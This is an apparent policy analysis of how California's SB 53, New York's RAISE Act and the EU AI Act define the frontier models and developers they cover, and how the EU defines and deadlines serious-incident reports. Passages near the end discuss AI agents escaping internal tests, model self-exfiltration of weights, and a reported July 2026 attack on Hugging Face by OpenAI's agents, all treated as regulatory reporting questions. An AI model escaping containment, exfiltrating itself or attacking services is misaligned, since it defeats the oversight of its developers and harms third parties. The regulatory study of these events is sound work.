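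GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model it replaced. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to advances in post-training, the work done on a model after its large initial run, called pre-training. Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New techniques for teaching models to reason then let developers cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now achieve what used to take $200 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure a rough estimate that depends on the benchmark.

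Earlier GPT models had each been about 100 times larger than the last. If GPT-5 had continued the trend, it would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

OpenAI's total compute use probably rose in the same period. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of OpenAI's projections, that the company's spending on compute for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Much of that pays for experiments, which don't count towards any one model's training run. So a legal test based on the flagship model's training compute would have shown a decline in a year when the company was doing much more research.

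Even so, training compute may still matter. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more of it than GPT-4.5 did, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon use as much compute as pre-training, and further gains would then require larger runs overall. There are no public estimates of training compute for the closed models of 2026, so outsiders can't easily check that forecast. They also can't check which of those models exceed 10^26 operations, so they depend on each developer to say whether the law covers it.

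According to Caputo (2025), when pre-training drives progress, regulators can see which companies are scaling up by tracking their chips and data centres, and can roughly predict a model's abilities from the resources that went into it. Both are harder when the improvement comes from a better method.

### How many models exceed the thresholds

A fixed threshold can miss capable small models and still cover more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (90% confidence intervals). By June 2025, Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above the lower threshold.

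Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. Under it, their median forecast was only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator that can study 15 models a year in depth would have to review most of them only briefly if the number rose to 60.

### SB 53's two tests

SB 53 tests the model's training compute first and the developer's revenue second. The compute test counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces. Heim and Koessler could reasonably leave out these later stages in 2024, when they usually added about 1%, but Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold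 every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. A model with 6 × 10^25 operations of pre-training would go from a total of 6.06 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 in that time, and only the later version would be a frontier model.

The definition doesn't fully settle which operations count. Suppose a training run crashes and the developer has to repeat 10^25 operations from an earlier checkpoint. The finished model reflects 9.5 × 10^25 operations, but the processors performed 1.05 × 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan list this problem and several others, including whether to count a failed experiment on the model, the compute used to generate synthetic data, or learning that continues after release. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting repeated work and discarded branches, because developers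 could otherwise leave much of their work out of the total.

The second test, based on revenue, determines how much a frontier developer must publish. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must publish a detailed safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Smaller developers must publish only basic facts about each model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

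Using the previous year's revenue makes the test easy to apply, but it also means that a developer whose revenue passes $500 million in March 2026 doesn't become a large frontier developer until January 2027. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. A small lab owned by a big retailer therefore counts as large from the start, because the retailer's revenue counts too. The definitions don't specify what "control" means, so a lab whose main investor holds 40% of the shares and several board seats could be a borderline case.

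An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The Legislature raised it to answer opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators. Revenue is a sensible proxy for whether a company can afford to comply, but a weak proxy for danger. SB 53 would not require a lab with no products to publish a safety framework, even if the lab raised $5 billion from investors and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations.

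### New York adopts California's definition

The New York Legislature first tried to cover labs like that one. Under the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it passed in June 2025, a developer counted as large if it had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that this covered more companies than a revenue test would, because most AI developers don't yet have significant revenue. A frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The act also covered distilled models, which are trained to imitate a larger model, if their compute cost more than $5 million, JD Supra reports.

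Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the Legislature amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the act would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. They replace the spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState says the final version also follows California on which models it covers, which suggests the separate rule for distilled models is gone.

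Suppose one company has spent $400 million on compute for frontier models and has no revenue, while another has $10 billion in revenue and has spent $80 million on a single run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Only the first was a large developer under the original act, and only the second is one under the amended act. The first is probably closer to the frontier, so the change made the law easier to apply but less accurate at picking out the companies closest to the frontier. It also spares companies from working out their status once for California and again for New York. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended act closely tracks California's in many respects. But the act has its own territorial limit, applying to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, as quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

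Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. It would cover any organisation that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The foundation warns that companies will find it increasingly hard to comply if five or ten more states write their own definitions.

### Europe's rule for modified models

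European legislators left the question of modified models partly to the Commission, which addressed it in guidelines in July 2025. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. The test is only indicative, so a model that can do only one narrow task may fall outside the class even above that threshold. The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher, and providers of models between the two have lighter duties.

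A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For example, if the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the company becomes a provider once it uses more than 10^25 on the modification. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't.

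The fallback solves a practical problem that SB 53 leaves open, because a company always knows how much compute it used itself. But it can give strange results. A company that adds 5 × 10^24 operations to a systemic-risk model becomes a provider if the model's maker keeps the training compute secret, but not if the maker reveals that it was 3 × 10^25. The rule also rests on the assumption that larger modifications matter more. Someone could strip out a model's safeguards with far less than a third of the original compute and not become a provider under the guidelines' test.

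### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these questions by applying the law to companies rather than models. As an example, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This trigger would not have moved in the wrong direction when OpenAI built GPT-5. They argue that it would also need updating less often, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models, and legislators without technical training can follow those changes.

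They argue in part that a duty attached to frontier models would not cover dangers that arise from something other than a single model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method, and a hostile government could use it to build powerful models of its own. An employee might sabotage the systems that keep a lab safe. Or a developer might run hundreds of small models together, none of them above the threshold, and get something as dangerous as a single large one.

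Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a law about models needs a way to count them. A company that adjusts a model's weights slightly every week could be releasing 52 new models a year or none. Laws about incidents face the same problem when deciding where one event ends and the next begins. SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model and each "substantially modified" version, but leaves it to large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide what is substantial. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found, and disclose important decisions in between, regardless of how many models were involved. "Major" is still vague, but they would rather argue about the risk than about what counts as a new model.

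They are more doubtful about triggers based directly on dangerous capabilities. If a law applied only to developers whose tests found a dangerous capability, developers would have a reason not to test. The Center for Data Innovation nevertheless wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on capabilities. That would avoid the bad incentive only if someone other than the developer did the testing.

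A spending trigger has borderline cases too. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building models that can reason and adapt about as well as people, and a carmaker could argue for years over which of its AI projects have that aim. The law would also have to specify whether to count the full cost of equipment when a company buys it or spread that cost over the equipment's lifetime. If a lab spends $700 million in a year on salaries and rented computing, and $1 billion on chips that it expects to last four years, its spending for that year is $1.7 billion under the first method and $950 million under the second.

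Companies might also split their spending among several subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example under the common-control tests in banking law. They add that so few companies are near the frontier that any such attempt would be obvious. This seems right for the largest labs, and SB 53's rule on affiliates already treats related companies as one.

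Three weeks before their paper appeared, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had argued against company-level tests. Newsom commissioned the group of experts who wrote it after he vetoed SB 1047. They warn that generic measures such as the number of employees could miss small but important developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and could cover huge companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. Like Heim and Koessler, they think compute thresholds may work best as a first filter.

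Counting only AI spending solves the problem of the huge companies, but not of DeepSeek. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their trigger might cover too few developers if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer to this. That may happen soon. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that any frontier capability will probably be widely available in less than a year, in open models that run on a personal computer. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the leading companies would still need special oversight because the newest risks appear there first. That is a good reason to have a company trigger, though such a trigger would not be enough by itself.

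SB 53 is a compromise between the two approaches. A model's training compute brings a company under the law, but some of the duties cover the company's practices, including internal governance and security. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that a law of this general kind could be a sensible intermediate step.

### Four cases near the boundary

The table applies the definitions to four invented companies. The last column uses Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample figure of $1 billion a year.

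| Company | SB 53 (New York's amended act is similar) | EU AI Act, systemic-risk class | $1 billion spending trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel site adds 10^21 operations to an open-weight model that took 1.5 × 10^26; spends $50m on AI | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Coding start-up adds 4 × 10^25 operations to an open-weight model that took 8 × 10^25; spends $300m | Probably not covered | Covered | Not covered |
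| Small firm trains a student model with 2 × 10^24 operations on the outputs of another company's model; spends $20m | Not covered, unless the teacher's compute counts | Not presumed covered, unless the teacher's compute counts | Not covered |
| Rich lab's largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations; spends $6bn | Not covered | Presumed covered | Covered |

The travel site resembles an example in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025). Airbnb makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download and modify. Since SB 53 counts the compute from the original training run as well as from later fine-tuning, Curl thinks Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer if it fine-tuned Qwen to answer customers. Airbnb couldn't easily check, because Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much compute it used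 to train Qwen.

The statute's definition of a frontier developer probably prevents this result. It requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Read most naturally, this means the travel site would have to use more than 10^26 operations itself, and it used only 10^21. A court could still reach Curl's result by reading the phrase together with the rule that earlier training counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends that developers leave openly available resources out of their own totals, which also supports excluding the travel site.

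But the reading that excludes the travel site also excludes the coding start-up, which did a third of the training behind a model that exceeds the threshold. Curl shares this worry and names the coding company Cursor among several that might avoid the law by building on open models. The European rule treats the two companies differently, because the start-up's modification used half as much compute as the original model and the travel site's used almost none by comparison. Curl proposes counting all the compute but limiting the law to companies with "a substantial AI development business". This excludes Airbnb, though a company like Cursor could still dispute what "substantial" means.

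For the student model, everything depends on how much of the teacher's compute counts. Suppose the teacher has 500 billion active parameters and took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and it writes 1 trillion tokens of text for the student to learn from. Producing text takes about two operations for each parameter and token, so this adds 10^24. The student's total is then:

- 2 × 10^24 operations if only its own training counts;
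- 3 × 10^24 if the text it learned from also counts;
- about 3 × 10^26 if the teacher's training counts too.

Only the last method puts the student above either threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* supports counting the teacher's compute and notes that a European Commission report does too. Curl thinks California may have to do the same to stop developers from escaping the law through distillation. But if one teacher has 100 students, all of them inherit the full 3 × 10^26 operations, even those that learned very little from it. The small firm also can't find out the figure unless the teacher's developer reveals it. New York's original rule avoided both problems by using the student's own cost. At Heim and Koessler's prices, though, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so that rule would have missed this student.

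If the teacher's developer had also made the student, SB 53 would still cover that developer because of the teacher. But the developer must report only incidents involving its frontier models. The law encourages reports about other foundation models but doesn't require them, so an incident caused by the student could go unreported.

A law that requires both tests can miss a developer like the rich lab, whose revenue doesn't matter under SB 53 because it has no frontier model. The lab may also be able to stay below the threshold of 10^26 operations without falling behind, by focusing on post-training methods that use little compute or by running its models for longer on each query. If it had ever trained a model above the threshold, it would apparently remain a frontier developer, since the definition covers anyone who "has trained" one and sets no time limit. Its newer models below the threshold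 would still not count as frontier models, even if they were better than the old one.

A law that covered any company meeting either test would include both the rich lab and a less wealthy lab with a very large model. It would also include high-revenue companies that do no serious AI work, unless the second test measured AI spending instead of revenue.

### Who can change the definitions

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review three definitions every year and recommend changes. "Frontier model" is meant to apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those with ample resources. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists what the Department must take into account:

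- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, with a duty to align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the act's purposes;
- the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether people can tell, before they train or deploy a model, that the law will cover them;
- how simple it is to work out who is covered;
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer.

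The last three closely match considerations that Bommasani and colleagues had recommended. They based the one about outside checks partly on an earlier New York AI law, which let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them and had few companies comply.

These criteria favour numbers that a developer can know early, such as planned training compute. A test of dangerous capabilities would do worse on all three, because nobody has the results until the model exists, experts disagree about how to run the tests, and outsiders need access to the model to repeat them. Training compute has a weakness too, since outsiders can't verify it for closed models. The committee's analysis says that the Department may still recommend definitions based on capabilities, because training may become more efficient and compute may stop being the best proxy. If the Department recommends such definitions,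 it will have to explain why a better measure of danger justifies giving developers less certainty.

The Department can't update the definition itself, although Curl describes it as able to. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers were covered, but the Legislature removed that power. The European Commission, by contrast, can amend the AI Act's thresholds through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, but such a general power doesn't normally allow an agency to replace a number written in the statute.

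California's first review is under way. The California Department of Technology said on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page that it would consider only comments received before 1 June 2026. The report is due by 1 January 2027, and none had been filed as of August 2026, according to the state's register (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). If the Legislature passed an ordinary bill in 2027, the new definition would normally take effect in January 2028, 19 months after the deadline for comments. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fourfold each year, as Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, it would increase about ninefold over those 19 months.

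## Europe's definition of a serious incident, 2024 to 2026

A company that knows the law covers it still has to work out which events it must report. The EU AI Act deals with this in Article 3(49), which defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly ..." one of four outcomes:

- (a) a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- (b) a "serious and irreversible disruption" in how critical infrastructure is managed or run;
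- (c) an infringement of duties that EU law imposes to protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to the environment or to property.

Two groups of companies must report such incidents. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, which are mostly used for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants, or as safety components of regulated products, such as lifts. Article 55 covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to this class.

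Article 73 gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance. It published a draft late, on 26 September, and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation page. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. At the end of May 2026 the Commission's page still had only the draft, and no final version seems to have appeared since. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is therefore the best evidence of how officials read the definition. It is unfinished, with bracketed dots in place of some examples, and even final guidance would not bind a court.

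### What has to go wrong

The Act defines "serious incident" without defining "incident". In its draft, the Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, and a malfunction as a system's failure to work as intended or to meet the performance stated in its provider's technical documentation. The Commission notes that the words "incident or malfunctioning" imply two different things, but says the distinction should not be treated as strict. Its examples, which cover both, are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour.

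These explanations can conflict. Suppose a provider states in its documentation that its program for reading medical scans will find 95% of tumours. In a year the program reads the scans of 1,000 patients with tumours and misses 50. Each miss is a misclassification, which is on the Commission's list. But the program performed as its provider promised, so by the Commission's definition it didn't malfunction. The provider has to look into 50 possible serious incidents if every miss counts, but none if only a fall below 95% counts, although the same 50 patients had their treatment delayed.

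A provider could also reduce its duty to report by promising less. If it promised only 90% in its documentation, the program could miss 100 tumours without falling short. Ortega's proposal to test events against a provider's written claims had the same weakness.

### What counts as an indirect cause

Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious only if it "leads to" harm, so a near miss does not count. The Commission treats an incident as the cause of a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. This test is broad enough to cover an error that only hastens a death, such as when a dispatch system sends an ambulance to the wrong street and the patient dies that afternoon instead of the next morning.

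The word "indirectly" extends the definition to harm that occurs through someone else's decision. In one of the Commission's examples, a system misreads a medical image and a physician relies on that reading to choose a treatment that harms the patient. In another, a credit-scoring system wrongly flags a person as unreliable and a lender refuses the loan. In a third, a recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the remaining candidates.

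The Commission would limit indirect causation to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Harm due to "unexpected errors" by users would not count. But a mistake becomes easier to foresee as it recurs. Suppose a recruiter rejects everyone who scores below 50, although the instructions say to read every application. The provider could call this error unexpected at first, but could hardly do so after many such cases.

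Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft guidance assumes one system, one occurrence and one cause. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and raised prices without explicit coordination, and the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped nearly a trillion dollars off market value within minutes. They want the guidance to recognise that unexpected behaviour can come from several systems interacting.

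If two systems were both necessary for a harm, each passes the Commission's test, and both providers would have to report. Their objection holds when either system alone would have been enough. Suppose two trading programs each sell enough shares to crash a market. If either one were removed, the market would still crash, so neither seems to be a cause. An authority could reply that a crash with one seller would have been a different crash "in its concrete form", but it would again face the problem of deciding when two events are the same. In the fuel example, it is also hard to say what malfunctioned, because each algorithm may have set prices just as its provider intended. The OECD's definition accommodates these cases better because it refers to "one or more AI systems" and a "series of events", while Article 3(49) refers to "an AI system".

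### How serious the harm has to be

For harm to health, the Commission adapts a list from its guidance on medical devices. The list includes life-threatening illness, any condition that requires a stay in hospital, serious psychological disease, and temporary or permanent impairment of a body function. The hospital test is easy to apply and has no minimum stay, unlike the US aviation rule, which requires 48 hours. "Temporary impairment" is much looser and, read literally, could include a sprained wrist.

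Clause (b) is the hardest to meet, because a disruption of infrastructure has to be both serious and irreversible. Most large power cuts fit one of the Commission's examples of serious disruption, "disruption in social and economic activities", but most of them are reversible. A disruption is irreversible if, for instance, it requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, disables a substation that takes years to replace, or causes the loss of patient records that nobody can reliably restore. If an AI system shuts down the computers of every hospital in a region for a week and engineers then recover everything, clause (b) doesn't apply. The provider would have to report the shutdown only if it met another clause, for example by seriously harming a patient.

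An exemption removes much of the remaining reporting duty. Under Article 73(9), some providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws have to report only infringements of rights. The Commission reasons that EU laws on critical entities and cybersecurity already cover electricity, water, gas and road traffic, so only rights violations by AI systems in those sectors have to be reported under the AI Act. On that reading, the provider of a system that rations electricity wouldn't have to report that the system had permanently disabled a substation, but would have to report that the system had systematically cut off low-income areas.

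This reading is doubtful, because the exemption in the Act depends on whether the provider is subject to the other laws. A grid operator is subject to them, but the software company that sold it the system may not be. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission tells providers to treat an irreversible disruption as a serious incident if their customer has already reported it under the cybersecurity directive. This instruction is hard to reconcile with the exemption.

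Clause (c), on fundamental rights, doesn't require the infringement to be serious, whereas the OECD's definition of a serious incident does. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for being vaguer about seriousness than the OECD's work. The Commission would count only infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", such as a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of a particular ethnic background. The reason for this limit is practical, because national authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of a report and don't want reports of incidents that need no action.

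"Large scale" has no numerical definition, and a court could reject the limit because it isn't in the Act. The limit also seems to exclude the refused loan that the Commission uses to illustrate indirect causation, unless the system treats many other people the same way. The clause also requires the provider to reach a legal conclusion. A court might take years to decide whether an employer's use of a recruitment system broke discrimination law, but the provider has 15 days to report.

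The Commission considers damage to property serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The cost of the damage is not decisive, but it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A destroyed tablet that cost €300 passes this test, while a €15 million repair to a ship that cost €400 million falls short of the €20 million required. An authority could correct such results using other considerations the Commission lists, such as cultural value and the effect on people's livelihoods, but the Commission doesn't explain how to weigh them. The 5% figure can't be applied to a company's own customer records, which have no purchase price.

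The guidance on environmental harm is the least developed. The Commission borrows four considerations from the EU's directive on environmental crime: the area's previous condition, and how long-lasting, extensive and reversible the damage is. It gives "contamination of environmental resources" as an example of serious harm but sets no minimum amount.

### Deadlines and the meaning of "aware"

A provider has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident. A widespread infringement is broadly a breach of EU law that affects the collective interests of people in several member states. The Commission would require such a breach to be a serious incident as well. Two days may be too short to find out whether a disruption is irreversible, so the Commission expects an initial report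 if that is still unclear.

These are outer limits, because under Article 73 a provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. The 15 days run from when it "becomes aware of the serious incident". This limit makes sense only if "aware" means knowing about the harm and the system's possible role in it. It then stops a provider from delaying its report by investigating slowly. An event is a serious incident only if the system led to the harm. If "aware" meant knowing that it did, the provider would already have to report at once, and the 15-day limit would have no effect.

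Suppose an AI system that controls a lift's doors injures a passenger on 1 March. The provider hears about the injury on 4 March, finds on 12 March that its software was probably at fault, and gets a legal opinion on 20 March that the injury was serious. It should report on 12 March, but the final deadline is 19 March if awareness began with news of the injury, 27 March if it began with the probable cause, and 4 April if it began with the legal opinion. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate spaces for the dates of the incident, its detection and the manufacturer's awareness of "reportability", but a provider still has to know which date starts the deadline.

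The deployer's awareness can also start the deadline, but only "where applicable", and that phrase is ambiguous. A deployer must tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, which the Commission takes to mean within 24 hours. If it can't reach the provider, it must take over the provider's duties. "Where applicable" may refer only to deployers who have taken over those duties, and the Commission mentions only the provider's awareness when it describes the 15-day limit. If the phrase applies more widely, and the building owner waited 16 days to tell the provider about the lift, the provider would already have missed the deadline when it found out.

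Nobody has put a number on "reasonable likelihood". The Commission uses "reasonably likely" and "more probable" interchangeably when it explains causation. A provider that sees a 30% chance that its software caused the injury could think the link reasonably likely but not more likely than not. The Act sets a lower threshold for deaths, which the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link.

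A provider can file an incomplete report and finish it later, which makes it easier to report early in a doubtful case. It also has a reason to classify the event before repairing anything, because it must tell the authorities about a serious incident before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The Commission counts software updates as possible alterations.

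### A definition for systems and a duty for models

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The digital omnibus, a law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It is less clear whether the omnibus changed the date of Article 73 itself, and an online copy of the article still gave the old date in early September. The date may make little practical difference, because Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems. If the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, providers have nothing to report before then.

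Model providers' duties, by contrast, began in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Frontier model developers are therefore probably the first companies that have to apply Article 3(49), and its definition of a serious incident suits them poorly.

Article 3(49) covers incidents "of an AI system", but Article 55 is about models. A model is a trained network, and a system is something built to run one, such as a chatbot or a coding agent. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission acknowledges in its draft guidance that the Act defines "serious incident" only for systems, but it doesn't resolve the mismatch there because the guidance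 is only about Article 73.

The mismatch is small when a chatbot on the market harms someone, because the chatbot is an AI system and its developer can ask whether the model inside it led to the harm. But if thieves copy a model's weights from the developer's servers, no AI system has malfunctioned, and none of the four outcomes has happened yet. The property clause doesn't clearly cover the theft either, because the Commission asks whether the owner can still use the property, and the developer can still use its weights.

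An agent that escapes from a developer's internal test falls between these cases. The model, its tools and the software that runs them probably make up an AI system even though nobody sells it, but the escape is a serious incident only if it causes one of the four harms. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

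The EU AI Act's *Recital 115* partly connects the two provisions by describing the duty as arising when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". "Development" suggests that harm during training or testing counts, even before there is a product. But a recital only helps courts interpret an article and can't create a duty by itself, and this one still requires a serious incident.

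### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the main attempt to fill this gap. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* describes it as a voluntary tool, written by independent experts, that helps providers show they comply with the Act. In Commitment 9 of the code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's life. They adopt Article 73's deadlines of two, 10 and 15 days for the harms in Article 3(49). They also have five days to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", an added category that includes cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights.

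Under the Code's glossary, exfiltration occurs when an unauthorised actor, or the model itself, gains access to the weights or associated assets in secure storage or transfers them out of it. Opening the files without copying them would seem to qualify, as would copying the weights, even if nobody suffers further harm. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

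The wording is still open to dispute. The five-day deadline applies if "the involvement of their model (directly or indirectly) led to" the breach. If a thief uses an employee's password to steal a model, the model had no part in causing the theft. The reference to unauthorised actors shows that the drafters meant to cover such thefts, but a company reluctant to report one could argue that its model's involvement did not lead to the breach. The drafters also left "serious" undefined here, so the company has to decide whether a brief intrusion that exposed one old model counts.

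The glossary's first paragraph creates another problem. Under it, the Act's definition prevails for any term in the Code that Article 3 of the Act defines. Article 3(49) defines "serious incident" without mentioning cybersecurity breaches, so a company could argue that a theft of weights with no further harm isn't a serious incident and the five-day deadline never applies. The argument is not strong, because it would leave the cybersecurity category with almost no effect. It would be stronger for a company that hasn't signed the Code, since that company has only the Act to follow.

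The Code's deadlines run from when the signatory becomes aware of "the involvement of their model in the incident", which settles some of the doubt over awareness in Article 73. For the lift provider, they would run from 12 March at the latest. Signatories also report when an incident started and ended, or their best approximation if the dates are unclear. They must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

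The Code also lets a signatory include several similar incidents in its report on the first, if they occur within the reporting period and the report meets the first incident's deadline. For example, if a chatbot gives three people the same dangerous advice about a medicine on days 1, 6 and 14, and each of them ends up in hospital, the company can file one report. Each incident must still meet the reporting threshold on its own. The EU's cybersecurity rules, by contrast, add up incidents that are too small to report individually.

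Signatories include data on near misses in their reports only if they detect a pattern that may be connected to an actual serious incident. If an agent escaped from a test but did nothing harmful, Commitment 9 would not require a report unless the escape itself was a serious cybersecurity breach.

The Commission published a reporting template for model providers on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The template's fields match the information Commitment 9 requires, such as the chain of events, the harm and the evidence of the model's involvement. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies somewhat more willing to report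 doubtful cases. The firm also points out that the template has no field to mark a report as initial, intermediate or final, although the Code requires all three.

Neither the Code nor the template is law. Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code, and a provider that refuses to sign can show compliance another way. Signing doesn't prove compliance, but it gives the provider a method that the Commission has accepted as adequate. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about how providers secure their models and monitor them after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Office can therefore ask a non-signatory how it decides what to report, but the only deadline in Article 55 is "without undue delay".

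### A doctor who follows wrong advice

To see how these provisions work together, suppose a hospital uses an assistant that a small software company built on a frontier model. A woman arrives with chest pain, and the assistant classifies her as low risk. The doctor accepts this and sends her home. Two days later she has a heart attack, spends four days in hospital and recovers.

The harm is serious because she needed hospital treatment, and the wrong classification is one of the Commission's examples of an incident or malfunction. The causal link is less certain. In the Commission's nearly identical example, a doctor misses a condition he would otherwise have identified easily, so the link here depends on what this doctor would have done without the assistant.

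Suppose prompt treatment would have prevented the heart attack. If the hospital's doctors used to recognise 80 of every 100 such patients unaided, the error probably caused the harm. If they used to recognise only 30, the error probably made no difference, but a 30% chance that it caused the harm may still be a "reasonable likelihood" that requires a report.

The software company might also blame the doctor. Suppose its instructions tell doctors to check the heart's electrical activity whatever the assistant concludes, and this doctor didn't. The company could call that an unexpected user error. But Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, so a provider can hardly call that tendency unexpected. The company would have a much better argument if the doctor had typed in another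 patient's test results.

Whether anyone has to report also depends on what kind of product the assistant is. The table covers cases where a causal link is reasonably likely, Article 73 already applies, and the frontier developer has signed the Code and knows about the case.

| Version of the case | Assistant's provider, under Article 73 | Frontier developer, under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant is a medical device | No report of the injury | Report within 15 days |
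| It is a high-risk triage system but not a medical device | Report within 15 days | Report within 15 days |
| It is a general chatbot that the doctor chose to use | Probably no report, as the chatbot isn't high-risk | Report within 15 days |
| It is a high-risk triage system but not a medical device, and the woman dies | Report within 10 days | Report within 10 days |
| A nurse catches the mistake before the woman leaves | No report | No report, as this is a near miss |

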